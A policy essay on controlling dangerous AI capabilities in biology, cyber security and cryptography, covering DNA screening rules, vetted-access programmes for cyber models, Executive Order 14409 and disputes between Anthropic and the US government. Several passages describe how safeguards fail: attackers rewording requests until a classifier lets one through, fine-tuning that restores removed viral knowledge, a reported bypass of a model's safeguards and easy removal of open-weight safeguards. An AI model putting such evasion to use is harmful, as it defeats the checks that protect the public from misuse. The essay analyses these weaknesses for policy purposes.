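Some biologists would rather keep a dangerous ability out of a model than restrict access to it. This approach suits models trained on genetic sequences, which learn to predict and design sequences much as a chat model learns to write. The developers of Evo 2, a model of this type that anyone can download, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viral sequences.

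Anyone could do that because the sequences are public. Biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed levels of control for biological data, based on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest rules would cover new measurements that link a virus's sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads, because an AI model could learn from them how to design a more dangerous virus. The proposal is easiest to apply to data that nobody has collected yet, since rules cannot withdraw data that thousands of laboratories have already copied. It also conflicts with the openness that NSDD-189 protects, so its supporters have to argue for each category separately.

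#### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders is an attempt to create through regulation the second barrier that nuclear weapons have by nature. Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and question the customer if it finds a match. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. Screening adds to their costs, so a supplier that skips it can win the order.

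On 5 November 2026 the US government issued rules that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify who their customers are and screen their orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing reporting by *Science*). The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

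A company that screens DNA orders faces the same choice of standard as the designer of a classifier. Comparing an order with a list of known pathogens is quick and predictable, but AI tools can now redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar and still does the same harm. A federal standard was therefore due to switch on 13 October from judging sequences by what they resemble to judging them by what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out eleven days earlier that the promised guidance on applying the new standard had not appeared. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is a research problem, and suppliers will presumably disagree about the answers, as virologists did about the bird flu papers.

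The November policy also has gaps that its supporters acknowledge. It covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. The policy applies only to federally funded researchers, although Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen everybody. NIST has to make the system work within months, and Endy doubts it will get the money to do so.

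Only Congress can extend the DNA screening duty beyond federal grantees (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require all suppliers to screen orders and customers, and California has considered a similar law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers would have to meet American rules to sell to American customers, which could spread screening to other countries faster than a treaty would.

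The policy covers new benchtop synthesisers but not those that laboratories already own. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require them to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says biologists have many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

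## Whether the method transfers to cyber security

Breaking into a computer network takes a laptop, an internet connection and skill, much of which a language model can supply. The attacker doesn't need to order DNA or steal plutonium, as someone building a biological or nuclear weapon might. The model can also carry out parts of the attack itself, which no chat model can do with a pathogen.

### The same request from attacker and defender

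In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, announced a flaw (CVE-2025-55182) that lets an outsider run commands on a company's server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses this flaw to illustrate how OpenAI treats different users. In the example, a user gives the model links to two public pages about the flaw and asks for a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of it.

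A security engineer needs a working exploit for a software flaw to check that a patch has fixed it, and a criminal needs the same exploit to break into companies that have not installed the patch. Both would type the same request and benefit equally from the answer. A chemist who asks a model about flame retardants wants a harmless product, but the engineer needs the harmful tool itself.

Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. The owner's permission makes this lawful, but the model has no access to the contract that grants it, and a criminal can claim to have the same permission. This problem does not arise for the nuclear classifier because nobody can authorise a member of the public to design a warhead.

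Much of the knowledge used in cyber attacks is public, unlike the details of weapon design. Software companies announce flaws in their products so that customers will install the fixes, and universities teach students how attacks work. A model mostly provides speed and labour, since attackers could already look up the information.

A text filter also misses part of the danger. In OpenAI's second example, the user asked the model to try the exploit on a live server by running a command that only reports the server's operating system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted organisations, wrote a program to look for weak points at the given address, try the exploit and record the results. It then ran the program and took over a test server. Neither the command nor the address looks dangerous, and whether such an attack is a crime depends on who owns the server.

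### The five conditions applied to cyber security

The table applies the conditions inferred from the nuclear project.

| Condition | How far cyber security meets it |
|---|---|
| One agency holds the decisive knowledge | Hardly: the NSA and CISA know a great deal, but so do software companies, independent researchers and AI developers |
| A classifier can separate dangerous content from ordinary work | Poorly: the request does not show whether the user has permission |
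| Few legitimate users need the dangerous content | Not at all: every organisation that tests its own software may need it |
| Experts can describe the content without revealing it | Mostly, since the techniques are public; flaws that nobody has repaired are the exception |
| Scarce materials give a second barrier | Hardly: an attacker needs only ordinary equipment |

Cyber security therefore combines easily obtained materials with many legitimate users, which makes a content filter hardest to apply.

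Suppose that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, about the rate in the nuclear test, and that an attacker keeps rewording a request until one version passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through in 20 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The attacker would trigger about 19 flags, on average, before the first success. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that recognises the idea behind a request will catch most rewordings of it. A developer that counts flags by account therefore has a much better chance of stopping the attacker than one that judges each request separately.

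Cyber attackers also find out quickly whether an answer works. If an exploit is faulty, they see an error message and ask the model to correct it, whereas a beginner in a biology laboratory can lose two weeks to bad advice.

Defenders in cyber security have an advantage that the other fields lack, because once a software company repairs a flaw, knowing about it is of little use against anyone who has installed the repair. An AI developer may therefore not need to withhold a capability forever. It can give the capability to defenders first, so that they can try to repair the most important flaws before attackers have anything similar.

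### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. In early April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations, the first partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could scan their own software. By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 per organisation, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

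On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. These include suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and makers of software that many other organisations rely on.

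Anthropic selects partners largely by what they protect. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, because a hacker who got into a partner's account could use Mythos to look for flaws in other companies' software.

Anthropic wrote in June that releasing Mythos to everyone behind a filter would take highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It explained that safeguards are hard to make both strong and precise because cyber security has both helpful and destructive uses. Ten months earlier, it had presented its nuclear classifier as a template for other national security fields. Anthropic's admission is better evidence of the method's limits than an outsider's doubts would be, because the company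 had a commercial reason to sell Mythos widely and more experience with such classifiers than almost anyone.

The admission applies to models as capable as Mythos. Ordinary customers can still use Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs using Anthropic's weaker public models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

Finding flaws turned out to be easier than getting them fixed. Someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software and write a repair, and users have to install it. Anthropic calls this the bottleneck and has begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Until users install the repairs, anyone who steals a list of 10,000 serious flaws can use it to choose targets. This is a worse form of the nuclear agencies' compilation problem, because each item on the list is dangerous on its own.

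Glasswing is small compared with the need. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing had reached no more than one in a thousand of them by June. Anthropic plans to give more organisations Mythos-level capabilities for specific defensive tasks through its Cyber Verification Program.

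It may not have long to do this. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI vets users too, but it lets many more people apply. In May 2026 it described three levels of access, and the React flaw shows how they differ. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refuses to write the exploit, or a classifier flags the chat before the model answers. The model offers instead to write a tool that checks whether a system runs a vulnerable version, or rules for detecting attacks in server logs. These cover much of what a small company needs, but they don't prove that a repair works.

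A user with Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to practise on. The model still will not attack a live address. At this access level, the safeguards also block stealing passwords, spreading malware, hiding from a system's owner and breaking into other people's systems. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a limited group of organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, will run the test against a live address.

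OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. An ordinary account therefore gives access to a model with nearly the same skills, and only refusals and classifiers keep users from them. If someone jailbreaks the ordinary model, vetting the customers of GPT-5.5-Cyber no longer helps. Anthropic avoided this risk by not releasing Mythos to the public, but that also left most defenders without the model.

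OpenAI has since reorganised its programme under the name Daybreak. An OpenAI help page from late November 2026 describes two levels for vetted users, Blue and Red. The table shows some of the models and how readily each helps with security work.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
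| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Ordinary customers can use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, but not its strongest cyber functions. The rules are stricter for GPT-6.2 Astra. Blue users in an organisation with Red approval can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, but they must use Red itself to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra.

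Applicants may have to prove their identity and describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI considers the risk of granting access and how much the applicant could contribute to security overall. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue. Only businesses can apply for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception. This limit disadvantages independent researchers, who may be skilled enough to need Red but have no employer to vouch for them.

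After approval, the extra help stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects and the user turns it on for a request. An organisation may not offer it to its customers. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses the organisation has listed in advance. Since June, OpenAI has also required individuals who use its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. These rules make an approved account harder to steal or lend.

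They do much less to check the target. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Vetting deals mainly with the user's identity. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their approved scope, so a dishonest employee of an approved company could try to use the model against a competitor. OpenAI could ask a user to place a code on a website before the model attacks it, as many web services already do to confirm ownership. This check would be harder for a tester hired to examine a client's private network.

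In the nuclear project, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, but no agency gave OpenAI one for cyber security. OpenAI says conversations with federal and state security officials informed its approach, but the company itself wrote the levels and chooses the users.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order sets up a procedure for identifying the most capable models and deciding who may use them early, but it does not list what a model should refuse.

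The procedure begins with a test of a model's cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop this "classified benchmarking process" and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They had to consult NIST and several White House officials. The NSA's director designates each covered model after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

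Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell from its own tests whether a model will cross it. The order lets developers ask about a model still under development. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks the model completed.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period is counted back from the planned release to those partners, although news reports often described it as access before public release. If a developer offered a model to the government on 1 March, the agencies could have it to themselves until 31 March, when companies such as those in Glasswing would receive it. The order sets no date for public release. It requires suitable protection for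 the developer's secrets and intellectual property, including against insiders.

Earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version, and a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory.

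The length of the review window matters to defenders as well as to companies. If rivals catch up within 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic predicted, a 90-day government review could use up a quarter to a half of the time in which only defenders have the model. A 30-day review would use up a twelfth to a sixth.

Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. This makes sense because a developer knows which customers can use the model well and an agency knows which systems the country depends on. However, Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for the choice. The order also doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree, although a developer that had joined voluntarily could presumably leave.

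A separate part of the order addresses the bottleneck in repairs by telling the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If 200 organisations scan the same free software library, the volunteers who maintain it might receive 200 reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. It would need very good security of its own, because its records would show which flaws had not yet been repaired.

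The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This approach suits cyber security because breaking in without permission is already a crime, while asking about it usually isn't.

#### What the ban on licensing covers

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to impose these requirements, but the clause doesn't remove any powers they have under other laws. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* overstates the clause by calling it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing.

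Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those powers, export control, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method.

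De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. She adds that nobody has published the criteria for selecting approved organisations. These events came before the voluntary framework existed. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. For a company that sells to millions of people online, that would be a much larger task than vetting 200 organisations.

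An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration completed the framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but gave no details of its contents, which the White House has kept secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system and asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to UK AISI because it tests many of the same models.

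### The cryptography discoveries

In the nuclear project, the government knew the secrets and had to decide what to tell a company. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the opposite position. Their researchers, testing unreleased models separately, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps payments, passwords and messages on the internet unreadable to outsiders.

The two companies described the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December, which OpenAI published. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Such a weakness affects every program that relies on the mathematics, and the remedy is to replace the method, whereas an ordinary software flaw affects one program and can be repaired by its maker. The companies recommended NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to resist future quantum computers. These rely on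 different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses.

#### Who judged the danger

The public first heard of the discoveries from the government on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies assessed, in consultation with the companies, that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

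That wording does not rule out a serious danger. An attack that took months of computing and worked only against a few valuable targets would be neither immediate nor widespread, but a bank or an embassy would want to know about it. An attacker can also copy encrypted data now and read it once a method becomes practical. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA warned that adversaries are already copying such data.

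The people who made the assessment were not independent of each other. The companies had found the weaknesses and had reason to avoid a panic about their models, and the agencies depended on them for the findings. Members of Trump's AI task force met companies that week, and Reuters reported a White House statement that the two sides had "reiterated the government's assessment". The statement added no new evidence, because many of the same parties were involved.

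An outside check of another discovery from the same week gave readers expert opinions to compare with the published research. On 30 November Anthropic published research in which an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography, which two of the post-quantum standards use. Anthropic had shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that members of the group explained their views in public. One said the attack would need computing power far beyond anything realistic. Another, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

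Matishak and Martin could not tell on 2 December whether the government's warning referred to this lattice research. The companies' statement three days later made clear that it did not. In the meantime, experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right about the public evidence, but the companies and the government had withheld the findings that would have settled the question.

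#### What the companies and the government withheld

The government did not identify the affected methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they would not publish how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Some other companies know more than the public does. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but could not yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting the government's advice.

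Cryptography has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so the secrecy seems to have depended mainly on the companies' willingness to cooperate. They cooperated, and they say they reported the weaknesses promptly, which is fairly good evidence that a voluntary arrangement can handle a dangerous discovery. But because the dates are secret, outsiders cannot judge how long the public waited for the warning, or whether the delay gave defenders useful time.

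ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays a comment from Axios that governments and companies have to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. A mathematician in another country now knows from the warning itself that the weaknesses exist, that AI models helped to find them and that they are not in the post-quantum standards. The NSA's guidance appears to narrow the search further. It tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some that websites and software makers commonly use, and suggests longer keys for RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. But the guidance does not state that any of these methods is broken, and none of them is approved for such systems. A reader who treats it as a list of the affected methods could therefore be wrong.

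The companies' own security plans may be a better sign of how seriously they take the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to replace it in their most critical systems sooner. Federal agencies have until 2030 to make part of the same change on their most important systems. Edoardo Persichetti, who studies cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, said in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

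#### A new restriction on content

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is closer to the nuclear method than anything else in cyber security, because the subject is narrow and most security engineers never need to invent an attack on the mathematics. The safeguards will cover the companies' internal models as well as their commercial ones, which makes sense because their own researchers made the discoveries.

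Cryptographers are the most likely to lose help, because their job is to attack the methods that everyone else relies on. The companies' statement defends this work, explaining that people come to trust a system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. So few people do this research that a developer could vet most of them. A classifier would have more difficulty with students, who learn the subject by breaking weakened versions of the same methods.

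## Secrecy, political pressure and developers who stay outside

Critics of these arrangements complain that outsiders cannot check them, that officials could use them to punish a company, that the main American testing centre is too weak, and that filters do not restrict developers who never adopt them. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others, and fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, moving the testing centre closer to the White House might bring it more money but make it less independent.

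### The unpublished framework

The Trump administration met the 1 August 2026 deadline for its voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 but did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so some of the companies being tested know more about the rules than the public does.

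The benchmarks and thresholds are legally secret, for good security reasons. Public test tasks could end up in a model's training data, which is why Scale kept the DualChem questions private. A developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it to avoid the review. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the threshold which kinds of attack worry American agencies most.

These reasons don't apply to the whole framework, which the White House has withheld even though it is not legally secret. Publishing how many days an assessment takes, or whether a company can dispute the result, would not teach anyone about hacking. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies the same way.

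The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise and position to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do research for the government. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

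The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified and, if officials rejected it, point to the criteria it met. Attackers would gain little from the published criteria, since they already know that water supplies matter.

Outside assessors would protect better against mistakes than against favouritism. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and a research centre that relies on the department's contracts may hesitate to contradict it. As a simple extra check, the NSA could give the congressional intelligence committees a dated copy of each threshold, so that they could see whether the agency had changed it after testing a particular company's model.

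Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects to the secrecy more broadly. He argues in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, which overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His criticism is weak for nuclear risk indicators, which have to stay secret, but much stronger for the rules on who gets a commercial product first.

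### Political pressure

A place on the list of trusted partners is valuable, and officials help decide who gets one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported extensive safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business's *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

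There is no public case of officials excluding a partner for political reasons, but such a case would be hard to recognise because the criteria are unpublished. The evidence that this government might punish a developer comes from a dispute over a purchase.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then failed to agree on terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

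In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it stop contractors from using the company's products in government work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic over its designation as a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public statements, protected by the First Amendment, about how the government should use AI.

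On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. The majority did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm.

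This reasoning is a problem for anyone who restricts dangerous content, because safeguards consist largely of refusals and updates. When a developer retrains a classifier after a government tester finds a gap, it exercises the same kind of control that the majority counted as a risk. The ruling covers only what the Pentagon and its contractors use, so developers can keep filtering their public models. But a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to offer the military a version that refuses less, and to say little in public about which requests its models refuse.

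On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force unless a court overturns it.

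Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint covered more than the two uses Anthropic raised in the negotiations.

#### Continued cooperation

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. CAISI renegotiated its testing agreement with the company two months after the designation, and in December officials met Anthropic to discuss safety commitments. The armed forces reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran after the contract talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model endangered them.

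The record mostly supports the view that the dispute concerned a customer's terms and did not spread to the work on dangerous content. The export controls of June 2026 are an exception. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government imposed them after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, said it had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after more than two weeks of joint work.

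By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the two models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for those models and future ones. These are reasonable promises, but Anthropic made them while most customers had no access to its best models, so it was hardly free to refuse. The promise about future releases also goes further than Executive Order 14409, which lets developers decline to take part.

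The export controls could discourage developers from sharing information with government testers, because developers have seen a reported weakness lead to a shutdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had given CAISI's testers their internal policies, and Anthropic had also disclosed weaknesses it already knew about. Nothing public suggests that the controls were a punishment, and the government ended them fairly quickly.

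Michael's second job makes this problem worse. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), he will use that role to build the system developers use to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Anthropic would then send its most sensitive reports to a system designed by an official who publicly calls the company a risk. Giving the reports to an agency with no role in defence purchasing would remove the conflict with few drawbacks.

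### A testing centre with $10 million a year

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported in November. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners cost $1.9 million, so CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about five such trials and nothing else. Running one every six months, as a co-author of that trial proposed, would take 38% of the budget to answer one question about biology:

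2 × $1.9 million / $10 million = 38%

For the British institute the same two trials would take about 5%.

Testing is also getting harder because more models now act as agents, which carry out many steps without further instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, and that testing only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. Someone has to examine every step, which takes more staff time than marking an answer.

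CAISI has struggled to keep a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers may want a strong testing centre because the alternative is several agencies making separate demands.

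Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is consistent with an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The three would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had reportedly asked six months earlier to help manage the centre.

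Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. They have a point, because a small office inside the Commerce Department cannot delay a release, but its findings might lead to a delay if they reach the president's staff. The extra money is still only a hope. The change also means that the people who test a developer's model report to the people who help decide which of the developer's customers get it first.

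CAISSI's closeness to political leaders would do less damage if it could publish its findings. An agency that answers to political leaders can still be credible if outsiders can compare its findings with what the leaders did about them. Without publications, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre influences decisions or whether officials ignore or overrule it.

The low budget matters less for some kinds of work. CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, and the NNSA does its own nuclear testing. CAISI also found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent with the budget it had. The low budget probably matters most for chemistry and biology, where no other agency takes the lead and the useful experiments are expensive.

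Companies could hire private evaluators instead. Amodei and Altman have both promoted this idea, although the Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either produce the evidence for their safety claims themselves or choose the vendor that does. It proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would not depend on the company they assess. Private evaluators still could not replace the government in nuclear weapons evaluations, because few of them are allowed to see Restricted Data.

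### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic's classifier restricts only what people get from Claude. Someone Claude refuses to help can switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which RAND's researchers found easy to do.

The value of a filter therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. This general figure may not hold for hacking or virology. Anthropic expected a longer gap in cyber security, estimating that other companies would take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos.

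Four months is short compared with the roughly sixteen months between the NNSA's first tests of Claude 3 Sonnet and the announcement of the nuclear classifier. If the lag had also been four months then, an open-weight model as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet would have been available for about a year by the time of the announcement. The work was still worthwhile, because the same risk indicators can protect newer models that are further ahead.

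A rough formula shows how alternatives weaken a filter. Let d be the share of misusers whom the filter blocks, and s the share of those blocked who can get equally useful help elsewhere:

share of misusers stopped = d × (1 − s)

With d at 95%, the filter stops 95% of misusers if none can switch to another model, about 48% if half of those it blocks can switch, and under 10% if nine in ten can. Nobody has measured s, the share who can switch. It is presumably low for help that only the most capable models can give and high for help that last year's models gave equally well, so developers gain most by concentrating on what their newest model adds.

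The four-month delay is more useful in some fields than in others. In cyber security, defenders can use it to repair flaws. In biology, it helps only if someone uses it to improve other protections, which are slow to build. The new federal rules on DNA orders, for example, take effect over 340 days, nearly three times as long as the delay. The delay matters least for nuclear weapons, because no model, open-weight or not, can supply plutonium.

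A filter also gives the developer information. If someone asks Claude about nerve agents and moves to another model after a refusal, Anthropic still has a record of the request. No developer has such a record if the person starts with a downloaded model. Many people who misuse AI will probably start with the familiar products, as the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting did.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. In principle, a hosting company could run a classifier on conversations with any model it hosts. The NNSA and Anthropic would have to agree to share the indicators, and a determined user could still rent a computer and run the model privately. But the classifier would cover many users whose conversations the model's developer never sees.

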